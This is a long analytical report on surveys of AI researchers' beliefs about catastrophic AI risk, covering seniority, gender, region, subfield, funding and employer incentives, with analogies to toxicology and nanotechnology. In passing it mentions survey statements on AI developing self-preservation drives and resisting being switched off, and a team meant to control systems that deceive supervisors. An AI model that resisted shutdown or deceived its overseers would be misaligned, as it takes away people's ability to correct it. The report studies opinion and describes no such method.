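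One reason to expect senior researchers to sound more worried is that they risk less by speaking out. A professor with a permanent post can call the field dangerous without much fear of losing the job, while a doctoral student who says the same may worry about references, funding and future employers. Hinton was 75 when he left Google in 2023 and began warning publicly about AI.

But a long career also gives people reasons for doubt. Someone who has spent 30 years on a technology may find it painful to conclude that it could kill everyone. Veterans also remember earlier promises. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Funding collapsed in the 1970s and again around 1990, after systems failed to match such claims. A researcher who lived through the second collapse can reasonably discount claims that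 superhuman machines, and any disaster they might cause, are imminent.

Job security should affect what researchers say in public but make little difference to their answers on an anonymous questionnaire, whereas doubt should affect both. If the lower concern among long-serving respondents in AI Impacts' anonymous data is real, it therefore fits the argument from doubt. It is also compatible with senior figures being prominent among those who warn the public, because they may be freer to speak and more likely to attract journalists.

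Eminence doesn't determine a researcher's opinion. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have similar honours and overlapping careers, but their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Veterans whose doubts rested on AI's past disappointments have seen much progress since the 2023 survey, but nobody has published a comparable breakdown showing whether it changed their views.

### Gender

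Women made up around 10% of respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey and 18% of respondents to UCL's 2024 survey, so any comparison of women and men depends on the answers of relatively few women. Women are also less likely than men to respond to some surveys. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, their share of respondents was 66% as large as their share of non-respondents.

The largest gender differences come from the 2019 survey, in which Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 issues, including biased hiring software, data privacy and the failure of critical systems. After adjustment for country and type of workplace, men's ratings were 0.28 points lower than other respondents' on a scale from 0 to 3, a far larger difference than chance would produce. Men also gave safety research a lower priority, by 0.48 points on a five-point scale. That gap is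 moderately large, at about half a standard deviation, but its exact size is uncertain because perhaps only 25 of the 284 people who answered the question were not men.

Neither result shows that women are more afraid of catastrophe. The survey's definition of safety research included making algorithms easier to interpret and more robust, which a person might value for everyday reasons. Men gave lower ratings across the whole list of issues, so the gap may reflect general attitudes to technology or different uses of the rating scale more than any particular fear.

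In AI Impacts' 2023 evidence, which is about catastrophe, however, women generally expected less extreme outcomes from high-level machine intelligence than men did, whether good or bad. Grace and colleagues don't give the size of the difference. Women in these surveys might therefore be more likely than men to want safety research prioritised, but less likely to expect extinction or utopia.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that women's greatest worries differed in kind from men's, with about 8% of women naming bias, compared with 4% of men. Almost everyone agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, but women agreed more strongly. The team had expected something like this because feminist sociology predicts that marginalised researchers' position in society will lead them to set different priorities. A similar idea may explain why members of under-represented minorities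 were more likely to think an AI catastrophe plausible in Julian Michael's survey of language researchers, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), though demographic correlations were weak throughout the survey.

The UCL team mentions no gender gap in naming existential risk. If women wrote 18% of the answers, they wrote about 670, enough to detect a gap of roughly 1.5 percentage points around the overall figure of 3%, so a large relative difference would probably have shown up. But a woman as concerned about extinction as her male colleagues would have named bias instead if it worried her more.

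### Country and region

AI Impacts compares regions by where researchers took their first degree. On the direct questions about extinction, the median was 10% for those who had studied in Asia and 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America. A small difference in opinion could produce this twofold gap, because the median moves in jumps.

On the question about long-run outcomes, however, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in every region. Researchers who had studied in Asia were slightly more hopeful overall than North American graduates. They gave an extremely good outcome a 15% chance rather than 10%, and a moderately bad one 10% rather than 15%.

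Differences over timing are more consistent. In all three published AI Impacts surveys, people with Asian first degrees expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than people with North American ones. In 2023 they expected it 11 years earlier than all other respondents as a group. The 2019 survey found the same tendency. Zhang and colleagues report that, in one of its models, the expected wait was 49% shorter for Asian graduates than for North American ones, though the usual conversion from logarithms gives about 38%. They caution that the result would not survive a correction for the number of characteristics tested. Researchers who expect powerful AI soon have reason both to hope for more from it and to fear it more, which could explain why Asia, the region with the earliest forecasts, is high on optimism in one question and on extinction in another.

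The 2019 survey also allows a comparison of Chinese and American graduates, though with only 20 to 50 people in most groups.

| Issue | First degree in China | First degree in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI safe and aligned with human values | 2.53 | 2.19 |
| Failure of critical AI systems | 2.58 | 2.57 |
| Surveillance that violates privacy | 2.10 | 2.50 |
| Risks from US–China competition | 2.26 | 1.90 |

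On the same scale from 0 to 3, Chinese graduates rated alignment higher and surveillance lower, but both differences were borderline statistically significant. The two groups rated system failure almost identically. The survey's examples of system failure were a regional power cut lasting several days and a trillion-dollar market crash. Asian and American graduates also showed similar support for giving safety research more priority after the team adjusted for other characteristics.

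"Asia" in these comparisons mostly refers to people who took their first degree there but work elsewhere. In 2019, 39% of respondents had an Asian first degree but only 12% worked in Asia, so at least two-thirds of the Asian graduates had moved away. So few respondents did research in China that the team left them out of its main comparison of trust in the American and Chinese militaries. Inferring nationality from the country of a first degree can also be wrong up to 20% of the time. These figures describe an internationally mobile group who publish at English-language conferences, and they may not reflect opinion inside Chinese universities and companies.

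Newer studies only partly fill the gap. About 8% of the UCL respondents who named a country, or roughly 300 people, worked in China, but the questionnaire was in English. The team found no substantial differences between researchers in the UK and the rest on any major issue, but its paper includes no such comparison for China. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, only 17 of the 211 experts whose region was known were in Asia.

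### Surveys in China

The most detailed evidence from inside China is about students. In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, the country's two most prestigious universities (*Survey*, 2024). Of these, 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, while 7.5% disagreed. According to a forum version of the paper, existential risk still ranked third among the students' concerns, behind surveillance and misinformation but ahead of inequality and bias. About 61% thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the US cooperated.

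Some of these students may become AI researchers, but their answers can't be treated as researchers' views. They ranked surveillance first, whereas the Chinese graduates in the 2019 survey gave it the lowest rating of all 13 issues. The two groups differed in age and occupation, and they answered different questions five years apart. Such different results make any general statement about "the Chinese view" of AI risk hard to defend.

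Question wording complicates comparisons between countries too. *Survey* also describes a poll of a Chinese sample by the Center for Long-Term AI. Only 27.4% wanted a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and another 5.65% wanted to pause all research on large models. But 91% supported making an ethics, safety and governance framework mandatory for large models used in social services. The same people could look relaxed about AI or eager to restrain it, depending on which answer a journalist reported. In an online discussion of *Survey*, a participant who spoke for the student project said it had translated many questions from Western surveys to allow direct comparison, but acknowledged that there was much less data from China. Translation helps, though a phrase such as "existential risk" may not have the same associations in both languages.

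Some senior Chinese scientists have spoken publicly about AI risk. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* profiles three who have discussed safety: Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen, who head state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, and Zhang Bo, a professor at Tsinghua. In 2023 Andrew Yao, one of China's most prominent computer scientists, signed a statement warning that advanced AI would pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. All four are senior, and the three in the profile were chosen because they were outspoken, so their views don't show how common concern is among the thousands of Chinese researchers below them.

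### What else differs between the groups

A gap in concern between senior and junior researchers, men and women, or researchers in different countries can come entirely from other differences between the groups. Veterans may be more likely than newcomers to work on older methods, women may be more likely than men to study fairness, and researchers in different countries have different employers.

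Newcomers and veterans can differ in concern even if seniority itself has no effect, because they may work in different subfields. Suppose that 60% of researchers who work on language models are concerned about catastrophe, compared with 40% of researchers in other subfields, regardless of experience. If 80% of newcomers but only 30% of veterans work on language models, then 56% of newcomers and 46% of veterans will be concerned. This ten-point gap is about the size of the one between AI Impacts' 20-year veterans and its whole sample.

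AI Impacts' seniority and region figures are simple comparisons, not adjusted for subfield. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their gender results for country and type of workplace, so those factors probably don't explain the gap between men and women. But they did not adjust for subfield, so women's higher ratings could partly reflect the topics they study.

Language affects who is in the sample. AI Impacts and UCL both found their respondents through papers in international venues, which publish overwhelmingly in English, so researchers who publish mainly in Chinese are missing. Those researchers may also have read less of the English-language writing in which people developed the arguments about loss of control. If they turned out to be less concerned than their colleagues abroad, the reason could be their nationality, their employer or what they had read.

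Concern may also decline with experience because of when researchers trained and who stayed in the field. People with 20 years in the field trained in a different era from newcomers, and colleagues who became alarmed may have moved into safety research, where they would count as new to their current field.

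## Does concern depend on what a researcher works on and has read?

If subfield helps explain why veterans seem less worried than newcomers, concern should vary by subfield. Few surveys have tested this. The clearest gap is between AI safety researchers and everyone else, but it is hard to tell how much of that gap existed before the safety researchers chose their work.

### Safety researchers, academics and engineers

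Field's survey received 111 responses from 1,090 invitations, most of which went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS. The rest went to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the fellows of a Cambridge AI safety programme that funded the study. Judging by the published percentages, 86 people stated their occupation: 57 academics, 14 engineers or researchers in industry, eight safety researchers and seven others.

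Field chose the questions by reviewing 42 interviews in which Vael Gates had put standard arguments for existential risk to AI experts. Field based nine statements on the experts' most common objections, and respondents rated each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the survey, AGI meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
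|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Existing ML methods can produce AGI | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The safety researchers' averages are consistent with answers from seven people. If so, one person changing an answer from 1 to 5 would raise the average by more than half a point. The gap on the off switch is too wide for one such change to explain. The three groups gave similar answers on self-preservation. Safety researchers differed from the others more in doubting that people could stop AI, and in believing that current methods might lead to AGI, than in expecting AI to resist people. Field published the survey in 2025,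 and answers about how close AGI is may have changed a lot since.

Field describes two opposing outlooks. In one, AI is a controllable tool, future systems will not have their own goals, people can always switch them off, and warnings of catastrophe are overblown. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop its own drives, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People who accepted one statement from an outlook tended to accept the others. Answers also varied with whether respondents wanted AGI. Those who thought nobody should ever build it averaged 1.8 on the off-switch statement, compared with 3.4 among those who wanted it soon.

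These clusters group statements, though, and the researchers themselves may not divide into two camps. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is a low threshold. Some researchers combined parts of both outlooks, since the 77% who thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe overlapped with the 43% who thought people overstate the danger.

### Unfamiliar arguments

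Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may stem more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Among respondents, 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal favours self-preservation. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, a figure that the paper's abstract mistakenly gives as the share who had heard of it. Scalable oversight, which covers ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, was unknown to 58% or known only by name. Even the alignment problem was unfamiliar to 33%.

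Those figures partly reflect how specialised the terms are. About 43% of the same experts were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard mathematical account of how a model learns from data. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. Roughly half of respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

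People who knew less about safety research tended to be slightly less concerned. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. Familiarity therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief, which hardly justifies the phrase "strongly correlated" in Field's conclusion. The difference was larger for scalable oversight. 15% of respondents who knew the concept thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of those who didn't.

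The safety researchers alone could account for most of the −0.23 correlation, because they need to know these terms for their work and are far more worried than the other respondents. If all of them knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and familiarity were unrelated to concern among everyone else, the published averages would still imply a correlation of about −0.19 across the whole sample. So the result doesn't establish that, outside safety research, ML researchers who know the arguments are more worried than those who don't.

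### Does reading cause concern?

Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents rated the nine statements, read one of four short passages assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. One passage was Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem. Another was from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy's warning about technological risks, and a third was a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED article on preventing malicious uses of AI, mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk and served as a comparison.

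Respondents were assigned passages at random, so worried people could not choose the more alarming ones. Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was not statistically significant. Field attributes this to firmly held worldviews, but the small sample could equally explain it, since only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each passage. The experiment makes a large, immediate effect unlikely. It provides little evidence about the gradual effect of the months that a safety researcher spends on the literature, because respondents read for only a few minutes.

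In the much larger AI Impacts survey of 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about them a lot gave a median chance of extinction or disempowerment of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about them little. When asked about long-run outcomes, the group that had thought more also gave a higher median chance of an extremely good outcome, 15% compared with 10%, while both groups gave an extremely bad outcome 5%.

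Another table in the same paper appears to show a much bigger difference. In it, 71% of people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the rest. The table and the medians can't both be right, because a group's median can't be 5% if 71% of its members answered above 10%. The medians are more credible, since only 38% of the whole sample gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance.

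Grace and colleagues caution that people may think a lot about the subject because it already worries them. Worry and reading can also reinforce each other, as when a student alarmed by a news story reads about alignment, becomes more worried and applies for a safety fellowship. Researchers could measure the effect of reading much better by surveying students before and after a course on AI safety, along with similar applicants who did not get a place.

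### Safety leaders and the wider field

Leading figures in AI safety give much higher estimates of catastrophic risk than ML researchers in general, though a simple comparison exaggerates the gap. In February 2026, ahead of a summit on existential security, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety and existential risk communities estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the middle half ranged from 14% to 50%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among ML researchers in 2023.

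But the two groups answered different questions. AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by AI, whereas the summit's organisers did not specify a cause, so a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would count too. Some attendees also had milder outcomes in mind. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. More than two years of AI progress also separate the surveys.

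Ezra Karger's 2022 survey allows a fairer comparison because specialists in existential risk and AI experts answered the same question about extinction from AI. Grace and colleagues report a median of 4.75% among the 15 specialists and 3% among the AI experts. The margins of error, roughly 2–14% and 0.5–10%, overlap so much that the two groups may not have differed. Not all specialists in existential risk are AI safety researchers, but the result suggests that differences in wording, timing and invitations account for some of the gap between 25% and 5%.

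Self-selection probably contributes too, as it did to the audience's mean estimate of 50.5% in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University*. One critic of the summit survey complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a particular set of ideas and had then recommended memos promoting some of those ideas. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading the memos, but this doesn't address the complaint about who was invited.

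People who work on AI safety hold different views of the danger. 73% of the leaders said the community should direct more resources to the risk of people using AI to seize power. On average, they leaned slightly towards directing fewer resources to takeover by misaligned AI, the scenario most closely associated with their field. That lean came almost entirely from those who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards directing more.

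### Publication venues

Where researchers publish seems to matter much less, but the evidence is thin. Grace and colleagues report that authors from NeurIPS and ICML had similar opinions to those from the four venues added in 2023, but their published comparison covers only forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones. The two groups' forecasts differed by about three months for high-level machine intelligence and by about six years for the automation of all occupations, which respondents expected to take 93 years.

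Researchers with similar forecasts of timing may still disagree about catastrophe. The venues are also too broad to represent subfields, since a computer vision specialist and someone who trains language models can both publish at NeurIPS. Julian Michael's survey covered one subfield, language processing, but nobody asked vision or robotics specialists the same question about catastrophe, so its results can't be compared with theirs.

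### Safety and ethics

AI safety and AI ethics researchers both study how AI causes harm, but they usually have different harms in mind. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety research to worries about superintelligence and loss of control. Ethics research grew out of work on fairness, accountability and the effects of deployed systems on disadvantaged groups. If a hiring program rejected qualified women, a safety researcher might see a badly specified objective, which could be disastrous in a more powerful system. An ethics researcher would be more likely to ask whose past decisions the program had learned from, why the employer used it, and how rejected applicants could appeal.

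The two communities also criticise each other's priorities. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument", common among ethics researchers, that speculation about extinction diverts money, talent and attention from people AI is already harming. Engineers, in turn, complain that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague to build into a model.

The distraction argument requires that attention to one problem takes attention away from the other, and that work on present harms does more good. It does not require that extinction be impossible. An ethics researcher could put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, as the median ML researcher does, and still make the argument on the grounds that nobody knows how to reduce that risk. A safety researcher with the same estimate might disagree about what to do, because even a small reduction would outweigh most other achievements.

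To measure the divide, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conference venues between 2020 and 2025. Using keywords and a language model, they identified 6,442 papers about safety or ethics, then mapped which authors had written together. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same community. Random pairing would have produced about half.

The 83.1% figure probably overstates the overall divide. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields, and Roytburg and Miller classed them as mixed. The paper's separate figures for safety and ethics authors are compatible with 83.1% only if the calculation leaves out these mixed authors, in which case the finding would describe only the more specialised half. Co-authorship also doesn't reveal beliefs, since people who agree completely about AI may never write together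 if one studies loan decisions and the other studies deceptive models.

Researchers in the wider field don't seem to draw such a sharp line. When Grace and colleagues ranked eleven scenarios by how many respondents expressed extreme concern, bias that worsens injustice came sixth and a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals came seventh. In 2023 they also varied their definition of safety research, showing half of the respondents four examples, including work on long-term existential risks, and the other half the same four plus a fifth about reducing bias. The fifth example did not significantly change how much priority respondents wanted society to give safety research. Most ML researchers apparently support work on both kinds of harm, or at least do not support one less when somebody mentions the other.

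None of these studies compares how likely safety researchers think a catastrophe is with how likely ethics researchers think it is. Many ethics researchers publicly object to the emphasis on extinction, but that doesn't show how likely they think extinction is.

### Scientists who build and scientists who study harm

Researchers in other fields have found similar differences between people who develop a technology and people who study its effects. For their 1993 paper *Politics and scientific expertise*, Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about environmental risks, particularly nuclear waste. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Views of these risks also differed by employer, regardless of the scientist's field.

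If the same pattern holds in AI, researchers who study harm should worry more than those who build systems. Field's comparison fits that prediction, although the sample is tiny and selection could explain the gap. The nuclear survey also suggests that knowledge may not be the main reason for such a gap. Life scientists saw more environmental risk in general and strongly opposed imposing risks on people who had not consented, so they may have been more cautious before they studied nuclear waste. Field's safety researchers also differed from the others on a question that was not about danger. They averaged 4.3 on the statement that some AIs may deserve moral consideration for their own welfare, compared with 3.3 among academics.

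Nanotechnology is a closer parallel, because its risks were largely unknown when scientists were asked about them. Powell interviewed 20 scientists for a 2007 study. The chemists, physicists and engineers who developed new nanomaterials generally saw little or no risk, while toxicologists and public health scientists stressed that the materials might be dangerous in new ways. (Virologists and epidemiologists later divided along similar lines over experiments that made viruses more dangerous.) Much of the disagreement in Powell's interviews was about how novel the materials were, and a scientist who thinks a nanoparticle is just a smaller piece of a familiar substance has less reason to expect unfamiliar harm.

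AI researchers also disagree about how novel their technology is. In Field's account, people with the tool outlook compare AI to other software, while people with the agent outlook think future systems will be more like a new species. But AI developers don't closely resemble Powell's nanotechnology developers in how they view risk. Most of Powell's developers saw little or no risk, whereas the median ML researcher gives extinction or disempowerment a 5% chance. Nanotechnology developers may not have been so complacent either. A 2007 survey of 363 American nanotechnology scientists and engineers found them more worried than the public about some risks, including pollution and new health problems.

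The sociologist Donald MacKenzie offered a different prediction, based on a study of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who made the guidance systems knew which assumptions lay behind the accuracy figures and had doubts about them. Officials who depended on the missiles but had not done the technical work were more confident. Opponents of the missile programmes and people committed to rival weapons also had doubts. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough because uncertainty is lowest among people at a middle distance from the work.

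For AI, the trough implies that researchers who train models should be less sure of them than the companies and customers who use them. Surveys of researchers can't test this well because "industry" includes both people who design frontier models and people who add a finished model to a product. Grace and colleagues found the same median risk estimate in industry as in academia.

A comparison with the public is more suggestive. Grace and colleagues compared their 2023 results with a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of 2,068 registered American voters from the same year. A third of the voters had tried AI, and they were generally less concerned about it than those who had not. The researchers were more concerned than the voters who had tried AI and about as concerned as the rest. MacKenzie would predict this pattern, in which users worry least. However, people who already feared AI may have avoided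 trying it, and the comparison covered worries such as misinformation and job losses, not human extinction.

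## Do employers, money and careers shape what researchers believe or say?

Large surveys don't separate frontier labs from the rest of industry, so they reveal little about those labs. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) learned more by interviewing 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked whether AI would take over AI research, how worried the interviewees were, and how colleagues talked about it.

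### Inside and outside the labs

The team invited 182 people for interviews, and 25 accepted. Seven of the 25 had written papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and eight came from related conference workshops. The other ten came through professional contacts and snowball sampling, in which early interviewees recommend later ones. Seven interviewees worked at a frontier lab and four had left one. Nine were at universities, three elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

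Twenty of the 25 interviewees considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that faster progress would make every other danger worse. Many of the same people doubted that progress would become explosive, and some scepticism of that kind appeared in 16 interviews, but only two interviewees clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement. Those who showed little concern were mostly academics. Lab researchers tended to see a clear path from current methods to automated research, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would overcome.

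The two groups also described very different workplaces. Everyone at a frontier lab reported regular discussions of recursive self-improvement, and one scientist was impressed that the company's leaders raised the dangers themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. At universities, one doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all, and another said that anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said scepticism was part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise an idea seem not to know enough about it.

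Some of the harshest comments about universities came from scientists at AI labs. One said that academics can't discuss AI risk for fear of losing funding, and another found academics less well informed about it than many politicians. These remarks are better evidence of what lab staff think of academia than of how academics behave.

The study has other limits. Most interviewees came from papers or workshops close to the topic, so the study probably missed academics who never think about self-improvement, and the real gap in attention could be wider. For the same reason, 20 out of 25 is not an estimate for the whole profession. Some of the professional contacts came from a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. Field alone devised the categories for the transcripts, and no second coder checked them. The team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort interviewees'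 positions for the charts that compare groups.

### What the incentives should do

Money can push a researcher's estimate of catastrophic risk up and down at the same time. A catastrophe through loss of control requires AI to become very powerful and then go wrong. An employee with shares in a lab has a motive to believe both that AI will be powerful, which raises the estimate, and that it will be safe, which lowers it.

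The medians for industry and academia match in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, so a large effect of working in industry is unlikely, unless opposing effects cancelled out. For example, a lab researcher might see an 80% chance of very powerful AI and a 5% chance that such AI would be catastrophic, which gives a 4% chance of catastrophe. An academic who sees only a 20% chance of very powerful AI, but a 20% chance that it would be catastrophic, also arrives at 4%.

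Other incentives should affect belief and speech in different ways.

| Incentive | Likely effect on belief | Likely effect on speech |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and equity | More faith in AI's power and in its safety | Less criticism of the employer |
| Investors | More faith in rapid progress among lab leaders | Bold claims about capability, with risks disclosed where the law requires it |
| Grants | Towards the funder's view of what matters | The same, but more strongly |
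| Peer review | More doubt about any claim without data | Fewer speculative warnings in papers |
| Promotion | Towards the views of whoever decides on it | Less talk of caution in labs, less talk of extinction in universities |
| Access to unreleased models | Depends on how the models behave | Less criticism from outsiders who want to keep their access |
| Confidentiality and non-disparagement terms | Little among staff, but outsiders lack evidence | Less criticism, especially of specific failures |

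### Pay, shares and investors

In UCL's 2024 survey, the largest comparison of researchers by sector, O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than those in universities or the public sector to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Almost no researchers in firms named environmental damage as their greatest worry, compared with 2% of those in universities and research organisations. Both results are what you would expect if self-interest shaped researchers' views, since public alarm and objections to energy use threaten AI companies' business.

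On training data, however, self-interest had little visible effect. Among industry researchers, 43% said companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission, as did 47% of academics. Such a rule would be very expensive for many companies that employ AI researchers.

Researchers at companies were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7% versus 4%). The UCL team's hype category covered exaggerated fears as well as exaggerated promises, and one answer complained about people who see AI as an evil, as if they were living in a science-fiction film. Some of the industry respondents who worried about hype may therefore have been dismissing the idea of catastrophe rather than criticising hype that benefits their employers. The team mentions no difference between sectors in how many people named existential risk. It also gives the same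 p-value, 0.00002, for the hype gap, the environment gap and an unrelated result about privacy. This is probably a copying error, so the strength of the statistical evidence for these gaps is unclear.

Investors influence what companies say more than what individual researchers say. One of the 25 interviewees, a start-up founder, said many researchers think mainly about superintelligence while their labs need to raise another $20 billion a year and show growing revenue. More sceptical interviewees thought the need for money gave labs a reason to exaggerate what their models can do.

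Selling shares to the public puts a different pressure on what AI companies say. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) says OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses are sound while assuring governments that their models are acceptably safe. Fortune (2026) notes that both must disclose risks to investors before going public, perhaps including existential ones. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Anthropic planned to warn investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company has legal reasons to list every serious risk it can think of, so this warning is weak evidence of what its executives believe.

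### Toxicologists in industry and universities

No survey has tested whether AI researchers discount evidence that would hurt their employer, but a survey of toxicologists came close to testing this for chemicals. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) compared how experts and the public judge chemical risks. A shorter account of the same research, also titled *Intuitive Toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic), reports that 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology completed the questionnaire. Those who worked in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government.

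The largest difference was over animal experiments. The survey asked whether respondents agreed that if a study produces evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, "we can be reasonably sure" that it will cause cancer in humans. *Intuitive Toxicology II* repeated the question in Canada, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) repeated it in Britain, where 312 of 857 toxicologists replied. The table shows the share who agreed.

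| Country | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

Industry toxicologists were the most doubtful in all three countries, but the gap between them and university toxicologists was 27 percentage points in the United States and only 10 in Britain.

Industry toxicologists' doubts were also selective. Toxicologists in Canada and Britain also rated the more general statement that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. In Canada, 68% of industry toxicologists agreed, almost the same as the 72% in universities. In Britain, industry toxicologists were more likely to agree than academics, by 52% to 37%. When the statement specified that the animals had developed cancer, agreement among industry toxicologists fell by 26 points in Canada and 22 in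 Britain. Among academics it fell by 13 points in Canada and rose by 2 in Britain. Industry toxicologists trusted animal tests about as much as academics did, or more, until the result counted against a chemical, so a general distrust of the tests can't explain this pattern.

Self-interest could explain the gap between industry and academic toxicologists, but so could expertise. Cancer studies often give animals very large doses, and 86% of the British sample thought that such studies overestimate human risk because some effects occur only at high doses. Industry toxicologists had more experience of product testing, so they may have had better reasons to doubt a positive result. Gender can explain only a little of the gap. Women tended to see greater risks, and they made up 23% of the British industry group and 38% of the academic group. That difference alone would produce a ten-point gap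 only if the share of women who accepted the cancer evidence were more than 60 percentage points higher than the share of men.

If AI researchers behaved in the same way, lab staff would trust a test that shows a model is capable and question a similar test that shows it is dangerous. But the comparison is imperfect, because an AI company can gain from some kinds of alarming evidence. Evidence that a model could overpower its makers also shows how capable the model is, whereas evidence that a pesticide causes cancer only harms the company that sells it.

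### Funders, reviewers and managers

There is little evidence about how grants affect what researchers believe or say. A lab scientist has said that academics fear losing funding, but this account is second-hand and doesn't show that any funder has rejected a proposal because the applicant worried about extinction. Some funders favour work on existential risk, which gives academics who apply to them a reason to emphasise that risk. Grants may therefore affect which academics emphasise catastrophe, and in which applications, more than they affect how many do.

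There is better evidence that peer review influences researchers, because an academic described it from experience. A researcher who spends years finding weaknesses in other people's papers may become wary of forecasts that nobody can yet check. Reviewers could be equally wary of a company's assurances that its models are safe, but interviewees mentioned this wariness only in connection with dramatic claims about progress.

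The interviewee who feared the "crackpot" label was a doctoral student, among those with the most to lose by speaking out. If such students keep quiet among colleagues but answer anonymous surveys frankly, that would help explain how academics can sound more sceptical than people in industry yet give the same median estimate.

Even where labs allow researchers to discuss danger, doing so doesn't necessarily help their careers. In September 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, released video testimonials from current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The researchers said labs celebrated employees who built new models more than those who urged caution, The Jerusalem Post reported. Rosie Campbell, who worked on policy research at OpenAI until 2024, said the organisation was becoming more divided into separate groups and that it was getting harder to influence the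 direction of the technology.

William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, gave the US Senate a similar account in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024). He recalled that the company had set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling systems that could deceive their supervisors. By the time of the hearing, the team no longer existed, and its leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. An ambitious employee who watched this might reasonably conclude that safety was a poor career choice at OpenAI, even if executives often talked about it. But these accounts come mostly from people unhappy enough to leave or to speak on camera, and contented colleagues might describe the same companies differently.

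### Confidentiality and the right to warn

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company (quoted in Willison, 2024). Even admitting that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the terms, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), raised the clauses in a letter to the company.

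Terms like these give people a strong reason to keep quiet without giving them any reason to change their minds. They also make silence hard to interpret. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post, estimated that more than 500 former employees might have signed, of whom only five had publicly said that OpenAI had released them. Piper replied in the comments that the company had almost certainly released most of them. One former employee explained why others might not have said so. OpenAI's email had lifted the ban on criticism but apparently not the ban on mentioning the agreement, so this person had asked permission before talking about it.

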